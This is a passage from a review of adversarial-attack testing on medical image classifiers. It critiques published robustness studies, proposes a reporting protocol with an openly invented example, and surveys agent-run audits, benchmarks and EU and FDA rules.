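Missing labels might also explain why the NIH model scores 34.38% on attacked CheXpert images, two and a half times its score on NIH images. CheXpert has no label for infiltration, and some sorting routines rank missing values highest. If the code used one of these routines, a prediction of infiltration on a CheXpert image could count as correct.

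### Attacks aimed at improbable findings

In a second experiment, Ghamizi and colleagues pushed each prediction towards findings that rarely occur with the model's original top finding. They tried three losses for each network, and the table gives the results for cross-entropy on NIH images. A low RISK score is meant to indicate robustness.

| Training data | Top-1 | Top-3 | RISK |
|---|---|---|---|
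| NIH | 2.69% | 12.43% | 0.17 |
| CheXpert | 1.19% | 8.19% | 0.19 |
| PadChest | 0.19% | 16.50% | 0.27 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.69% | 1.75% | 0.24 |
| RSNA | 0% | 0% | 0.24 |
| Mixture | 3.00% | 11.12% | 0.26 |

The two measures differ most on the PadChest model, which is the best of the six on top-3 and the worst on RISK. The NIH model leads in only two of nine comparisons (top-1, top-3 and AUROC, with three losses each), although the paper says it is the most robust on accuracy and AUROC whichever loss the attack uses. The NIH model does have the lowest RISK with all three losses.

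The NIH model's top-1 score fell from 13.78% under the untargeted attack to 2.69% under the risk-based attack. Ghamizi and colleagues take the drop as evidence that risk-based attacks are more successful. But any error counts as a success for an untargeted attack, so at the same budget a well-run one should lower the score at least as much as an attack with a narrower aim. If the budgets and scoring were the same, 13.78% overestimated the model's robustness, and the true figure is at most 2.69%.

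They may not have been the same. The paper gives no budget for the targeted attack. It also says that the accuracy scores in this experiment measure error against the model's original prediction, but it defines k-accuracy using the correct labels. Every model would start at 100% if measured against its own original predictions, so the fall from 13.78% to 2.69% would compare two different quantities.

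Three of the six models have an AUROC of exactly 0.50 with all three losses. Nine separate measurements are unlikely to all give that value, so a default value in the code seems a more likely explanation.

### Are multi-label models easier to attack?

Ghamizi and colleagues base their claim on the idea that multi-label classifiers have "more blended" decision boundaries. For this they cite only Mądry and colleagues, whose experiments used classifiers that pick one answer. Ghamizi and colleagues also misreport the results of Ma and colleagues as showing that vulnerability falls with more labels. In fact, accuracy tended to fall with more classes, which would suit their argument better, although those models also gave a single answer per image.

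Rao and colleagues concluded the opposite, that multi-label classifiers are harder to attack. The several targeted attacks they tried performed poorly, but their untargeted attacks worked very well, with white-box PGD lowering AUROC to between 0.03 and 0.09 on four networks. Their evidence therefore concerns attackers who want a particular set of labels, and they had no single-label model for comparison.

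Whether Xu and colleagues' multi-label classifier was more robust than their two single-answer classifiers depends on what counts as a successful attack. The same four-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 0% on the single-answer classifiers and 45% on the multi-label one, which covers 14 chest diseases. If that 45% is the share of individual labels that were correct, as seems likely, the average image went from about two wrong labels to nearly eight. An attacker who needed only one new error would then have succeeded on almost every image.

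Pal and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they attacked one-disease and 15-disease versions of the same three architectures. PGD did more damage to the one-disease DenseNet than to the 15-disease one, but far less to the one-disease ResNet and EfficientNet. Given the signs of a weak PGD attack noted earlier, the study doesn't settle the question.

The strength of the links between a model's outputs may matter more than the number of outputs. *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* argues that a multi-label model is easier to attack when a change that flips one label tends to flip others too. Such links help an attacker who wants many errors, but could hinder one who wants to change a single finding without affecting the rest.

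### What survives, and what to run again

| Conclusion in the paper | Status |
|---|---|
| The ranking of models depends on the score | Survives |
| Scores under attack vary with training and test data | Survives, but the differences may predate the attack |
| The better architecture depends on the test data | Needs several training runs of each network, and clean scores |
| The NIH model is ten times more robust than the CheXpert model | Needs clean scores on findings that both models learned |
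| PGD falls far short of 100% success | Needs a stronger attack and yes-or-no predictions |
| Attacks aimed at improbable findings are more successful | Needs equal budgets and the same scoring |
| Mixing datasets makes models less robust | Contradicted by top-3, where the mixture model comes second of six under white-box attack |
| Multi-label models are easier to attack | Untested by this experiment |

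The claim about PGD looks weak even by the paper's own definition of success, which gives top-1 success rates of 86% to 98% on NIH images.

The paper's advice to state a realistic threat model and choose a metric that suits the task doesn't depend on any of these numbers. For the rest, a re-run would need the following steps:

1. Run every network on the unaltered images and publish the top-1 and top-3 scores. This needs no attack, and it would show at once whether the transferred attacks did anything.
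2. Restrict the comparison to the seven findings that NIH, CheXpert, PadChest and MIMIC-CXR all label: atelectasis, consolidation, edema, effusion, an enlarged heart, pneumonia and pneumothorax. The RSNA model can take part only for pneumonia, and only on NIH images that were not in its training set.
3. Score each finding as present or absent at a fixed threshold, and report false alarms on images without findings separately.
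4. Define ε on the 0-to-1 scale and convert it to the networks' input range, where 1/255 is about 8 units.
5. Attack each finding's margin separately with Auto-PGD, at budgets from zero to the full range.
6. Repeat the transfer test with the pixels of each perturbation shuffled. If the scores stay the same, the surrogate's gradients contributed nothing.
7. Give the targeted and untargeted attacks the same budgets, and score both against the correct labels.
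8. Add an adversarially trained network, and train each architecture several times.
9. Train a yes-or-no classifier for effusion on the same images and architecture as a multi-label one, then attack only the effusion output of each. Any difference would come from the additional labels.

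## A protocol for comparable results

The re-run proposed above would repair one study, but to compare results between studies, teams have to make the same choices in the same order and settle most of them before running an attack.

### The steps in order

| Step | Output | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the threat model | One testable sentence, plus the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, queries and permitted change | Applying the result to a different attacker |
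| 2. Fix the preprocessing and the budget | A script that goes from stored file to score, with ε in Hounsfield units or stored levels | Budgets that mean different things, or changes that vanish when the file is saved |
| 3. Measure clean results at home and outside | Results per finding at frozen thresholds | Blaming the attack for errors that were already there |
| 4. Run a standard attack set adapted to the output type | For each image, whether any attack succeeded | Robustness that comes from a weak attack |
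| 5. Add an adaptive attack if there is a defence | The same list, with the defence switched on | Credit for a defence that only stops attackers who don't know about it |
| 6. Run the diagnostic checks | A list of checks with their numbers | Masked gradients and faulty code |
| 7. Repeat over several budgets and plot the results | A curve from zero to the full range | A ranking that holds at only one ε |
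| 8. Report each finding with intervals | Rates of hidden and invented disease, and the spread over training runs | Rare findings lost in an average, and differences due to chance |
| 9. Have clinicians read a sample | How often their diagnosis changes, with unaltered images as a control | Counting a real change in the evidence as a successful attack |
| 10. Release weights, code and altered images | Files that others can attack again | Results that nobody can correct |

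The claim should be specific enough that the results could prove it wrong. "The model is robust to adversarial attacks" is too vague to test. A testable version is "An attacker who has the weights and may change each pixel by up to 8 stored levels can hide fewer than half of the pneumothoraces the model detects." The team should also write down the main budget, the thresholds and the definition of success before the first attack, so that nobody can choose them to suit the results.

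The team may need to return to an earlier step after seeing some results. If a diagnostic check fails, the attack needs repair, so running the checks on about 100 images before attacking the whole test set saves time. If clinicians change their diagnosis more often on altered scans than on unaltered scans they read twice, the perturbation budget was probably too large.

For the plot, the team can start with a budget below one grey level and double it each time, which covers a wide range with few runs. An image broken at one budget counts as broken at every larger one, so the team can skip it from then on. But skipping broken images would hide any rise in accuracy as the budget grows, so the team should also attack a subset of 100 images from scratch at every budget. If the curves of two models cross, neither model is more robust overall, and the report should give the budget at which they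 cross.

Teams often cannot release all their test images and model weights. Some collections, including MIMIC-CXR, forbid users to repost the images. If the data agreement allows it, a team can instead publish each perturbation with the image's identifier, so that anyone with access to the collection can rebuild the altered scan. A company that wants to keep its weights secret could give them to an independent tester under contract and publish the tester's results.

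### A filled-in report

The classifier, the hospitals and every number in this table are invented. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | Home hospital | Outside hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An attacker with the weights can hide fewer than half of the detected pneumothoraces at 8 stored levels | Same |
| Model | DenseNet-121 with one sigmoid output, adversarially trained three times; middle run shown | Same |
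| Attacker | Alters the file before it reaches the PACS; knows the weights, preprocessing and threshold | Same |
| Image file | 12-bit; display window of 2,048 stored levels; shrunk to 512 × 512 | Same format, different scanner |
| Main budget | 8 stored levels per pixel, about 1/255 of the window | Same |
| Contrast of the faintest pneumothorax edge | 60 stored levels | 52 stored levels |
| Patients with and without pneumothorax, one image each | 200 and 800 | 150 and 850 |
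| Threshold | 0.31, set on other home patients | 0.31 |
| Detected, no attack | 170 of 200: 85% (79–89%) | 111 of 150: 74% (66–80%) |
| Correctly cleared, no attack | 736 of 800: 92% (90–94%) | 765 of 850: 90% (88–92%) |
| AUROC, no attack | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Attacks | Auto-PGD on the margin (100 steps, 5 restarts), FAB, Square (5,000 queries), transfer from another training run | Same |
| Adaptive attack | None: no input cleaning, detector or randomness | Same |
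| Detected cases hidden, 4 levels | 34 of 170: 20% (15–27%) | 28 of 111: 25% (18–34%) |
| Detected cases hidden, 8 levels | 68 of 170: 40% (33–48%) | 54 of 111: 49% (40–58%) |
| Detected cases hidden, 16 levels | 119 of 170: 70% (63–76%) | 87 of 111: 78% (70–85%) |
| False findings in cleared images, 4 levels | 74 of 736: 10% (8–12%) | 92 of 765: 12% (10–15%) |
| False findings in cleared images, 8 levels | 184 of 736: 25% (22–28%) | 230 of 765: 30% (27–33%) |
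| False findings in cleared images, 16 levels | 390 of 736: 53% (49–57%) | 459 of 765: 60% (56–63%) |
| AUROC with all images attacked, 8 levels | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Cases hidden at 8 levels, range over training runs | 37–44% | 45–53% |
| Check: full range | Every correct answer overturned | Every correct answer overturned |
| Check: cases hidden by one-step FGSM, 8 levels | 51 | 43 |
| Check: cases hidden only by Square or transfer, 8 levels | 0 | 1 |
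| Check: cases hidden by random noise, 8 levels | 1 | 2 |
| Check: pixels with zero gradient at the start | 3%, all outside the display window | 4%, all outside the display window |
| Radiologists' diagnosis changed, altered images, 8 levels | 1 of 60 (0–9%) | 1 of 60 (0–9%) |
| Radiologists' diagnosis changed, unaltered images read twice | 2 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Released | Weights, code and perturbations | Counts only; the hospital doesn't share images |

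The claim holds at the home hospital for the attacks tested, because the whole interval for 8 levels is below 50%. At the outside hospital the interval runs from 40% to 58%, so the result there is inconclusive.

Under an attack of 8 levels, the model still detects 51% of all pneumothoraces in internal data and 38% in external data. Most of this 13-point gap exists without the attack, when the detection rates differ by 11 points (± 9). Among cases detected without the attack, the share that the attack hides differs by 9 points (± 12) between the two datasets, so that difference could be due to chance.

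Apart from the full-range check, the table stops at ε = 16 levels because at ε = 32, 2ε would be 64 levels, more than the contrast of the faintest pneumothorax at either hospital.

### What a small team can leave out

The attacks themselves are practical to run on a model with one output. Each image in the example needs roughly 7,100 passes through the network per budget, assuming a gradient step takes as much compute as three ordinary passes. Attacking the 1,782 correctly classified images at four budgets takes about 51 million passes. At 500 images a second, a plausible speed on one modern graphics card, this would take 28 hours, or three and a half days for all three training runs. A model with 14 findings would need about seven weeks if the team attacked each finding separately, so the team would have to choose a few that matter.

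Other steps can take more computing or time. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. The radiologists in the example each read 360 images, about six hours of work at one minute per image. Getting images from another hospital may take longer than everything else.

| Part of the protocol | Reduced version | What the team gives up |
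|---|---|---|
| Claim, threat model, budget in stored units | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Clean results | A public collection stands in for the outside hospital | Evidence about the hospital that will use the model |
| Attacks | Auto-PGD on the margin with five restarts and Square with 1,000 queries, on 100 detected cases and 100 cleared images | Precision: margins of up to ± 10 points for each rate |
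| Adaptive attack | Unchanged if there is a defence | Nothing |
| Checks | Full range, one-step comparison and zero gradients | Some chance of noticing a weak attack |
| Budgets | Three | Detail in the curve |
| Training runs | One | Any claim about an architecture or training method |
| Clinicians | None, if 2ε is far below the contrast of the faintest finding | Direct evidence that the diagnosis survives |

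On the same graphics card, the attacks in this version take under an hour for a model without a defence. The results can still support a claim that the model is vulnerable. If an attack makes the model miss 90 of 100 cases it had detected, the true rate for that attack is probably at least 83%. If the model misses only 10, the team can report that this attack mostly failed, but not that the model is robust. The team also cannot rank two models unless they differ greatly, because the margin of error on the difference between two separate samples of 100 cases can reach 14 percentage points.

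The reduced version is usually enough for a classifier without a defence, since most such models fail badly. Anyone who claims that a defence works should run the full protocol.

Fast screening tools could help a team decide which of many models to attack fully. Talluri describes a score, the Robustness Diagnostic Index, that needs no attack and takes about a thirtieth of the time. On photograph classifiers, its rankings agreed with AutoAttack's at a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81, which means it put up to about one pair of models in ten in the opposite order. The study tested only convolutional networks, so a medical team shouldn't publish the score in place of attack results.

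### Could an AI agent run the tests?

Many hospitals have nobody who can write an adversarial attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and a written specification with pseudocode, and had to write its own program for four tests: FGSM; a simplified attack that moves inputs towards the opposite class; a check of whether the model's probabilities are accurate; and an attempt to identify which patients were in the training data. The agent then combined the results into a score from 0 to 100.

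| Agent | Runs completed correctly | Cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

In most of its failed runs, GPT-4o stopped before writing its report. In one run, it got all four parts right but added them up wrongly. Claude took about 25 minutes to audit all six models in the study.

These results don't transfer directly to scans. The models were small and took tables as input, such as measurements of breast cells or the vital signs of intensive care patients. The grading also checked only whether an agent's numbers matched a reference solution, so an agent that reproduced a weak attack got full marks.

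The reference solution may well contain one. Two of the six models, both built from decision trees and trained on attacked data, kept their full AUROC under FGSM. Trees have no gradients, so the attack used those of a simpler surrogate model, and Eniolade acknowledges that the perturbations may have been little better than noise. The scoring is also a problem because FGSM counts for only 35% of the total. A model that fails the FGSM test completely but does perfectly on the other three can still score 65, enough for the verdict "conditional".

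Agents can therefore probably run the routine parts of the protocol, including the diagnostic checks, for a few dollars if someone gives them a sound specification. Designing an adaptive attack is harder. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of real ones. Newer agents probably do better, but a person who understands attacks should still review the result.

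### What a shared benchmark supplies

RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, already provides much of this protocol for photograph classifiers. It fixes the test images, the perturbation budget and the attack. Its main list tests every model with AutoAttack on the same small photographs at ε = 8/255. The leaderboard generally excludes models that rely on randomness or have zero gradients, because AutoAttack can overestimate their robustness. Outsiders can download the weights of many listed models and try stronger attacks, and the maintainers lower a model's score when such an attack succeeds.

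Developers can tune their models to a fixed test. Talluri describes a later benchmark, MultiRobustBench, that tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst of these for each model, accuracy fell below that of random guessing. A high place on a leaderboard therefore supports a claim only about the listed kind of change.

There appears to be no maintained medical equivalent in 2026. Several resources supply parts of one.

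| Resource | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| MedMNIST-C | Medical test images with standard corruptions | Attacks, and images of clinical size |
| WILDS, which includes CAMELYON17 | A leaderboard for tissue images from an unseen hospital | Attacks |
| TorchXRayVision | Chest X-ray models and a common way to load the datasets | Fixed attacks, budgets and thresholds |
| AttackBench | Attack code compared under equal conditions | Medical images |

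Unlike RobustBench, a medical benchmark would need perturbation budgets in the units of each scan, a separate score for each finding, a clinician's reading of the altered images, and test patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. It would also need funding for maintenance. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks, but Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act does not specify who should build and maintain them.

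### Two studies that both tested "robustness"

Benchmarks and regulations also need to define robustness. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers that used the term for very different tests. One is the kidney cancer study by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, described earlier.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Microscope slides | Chest X-rays |
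| Network | ResNet | Inception-v3 |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Test data | Slides from Aachen, Germany | Other Shenzhen images, and NIH images from the United States |
| What "robustness" meant | Resistance to six attacks | Performance on a different population |
| Measure | AUROC before and after, and attack success rate | AUROC before and after |

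Tamponi and colleagues conclude that each use of AI needs its own list of relevant changes. They consider manipulation a plausible risk in digital pathology, and expect the tuberculosis classifier to face a shift in population. Robustness tests of both could report that AUROC fell from 0.9 to 0.7, but the results would not be comparable because they would measure the effects of different changes.

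That division is less convincing than the comparison itself. Chest X-rays are as easy to alter as microscope slides, and pathology classifiers will also be used in new hospitals. The two teams asked different questions, but hospitals need answers to both. The tuberculosis test changed the labels as well as the population, because the NIH images are labelled for features associated with tuberculosis, not for confirmed disease. A drop in AUROC on that test could come from either change.

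### What laws and guidelines ask for

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Does it ask for adversarial testing? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Indirectly: it requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, not binding | Indirectly: it lists model evasion as a risk to address |
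| FDA guidance on device cybersecurity | Final, not binding | No: it recommends general security tests, such as penetration tests |
| CLAIM | Voluntary checklist for papers on AI in medical imaging | No |
| TRIPOD+AI | Voluntary checklist for papers on prediction models | No |
| FUTURE-AI | Voluntary guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare | Indirectly: it advises protection against adversarial attacks and regular checks of that protection |

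None of the six names an attack, a budget or a pass mark.

The European Commission's *Article 15* separates the two meanings of robustness. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, which would include many changes of scanner. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare its accuracy under attack, so a hospital could buy a compliant classifier without learning how easily an attack could make it fail.

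The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and gave AI in medical devices an extra year to comply. The rules cover devices that need an outside body's approval, as most diagnostic software does. Products on the market before August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may then limit how parts of Articles 9 to 15 apply to products covered by that law.

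Standards are supposed to turn Article 15 into tests, and a company that follows an official one can presume that it complies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, has appeared. The rest are still in development after two missed deadlines. Tamponi and colleagues mention a planned international standard on testing neural networks against attacks and distribution shift, but doubt that a single document can be detailed enough for every use.

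In the United States, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is still a draft. The agency aims to finalise it by the end of September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the AI risks that companies should address under the draft when they apply to sell a connected device include data poisoning, model theft and model evasion, which is another name for attacks with adversarial examples.

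The FDA draft supplements broader cybersecurity guidance from 2023, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. The security firm Blue Goat Cyber refers to a newer version of the 2023 guidance, dated February 2026.

FDA reviewers are already asking about the security of AI devices, before the final text is out. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in these questions, including for some devices whose only connection is a USB port. Its examples are data poisoning, data management and access to personal data, so it is unclear how often reviewers ask about altered images.

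Researchers have the most freedom under the reporting guidelines. They could complete both the CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI checklists without running an adversarial attack. CLAIM, last updated in 2024, has an item on robustness or sensitivity analysis, but a test with random noise would satisfy it. TRIPOD+AI, also from 2024, covers differences in performance between hospitals and patient groups. FUTURE-AI, published in 2025, has robustness as one of its six principles, but there the term refers to variation in equipment, staff and patients. It covers attacks under security.
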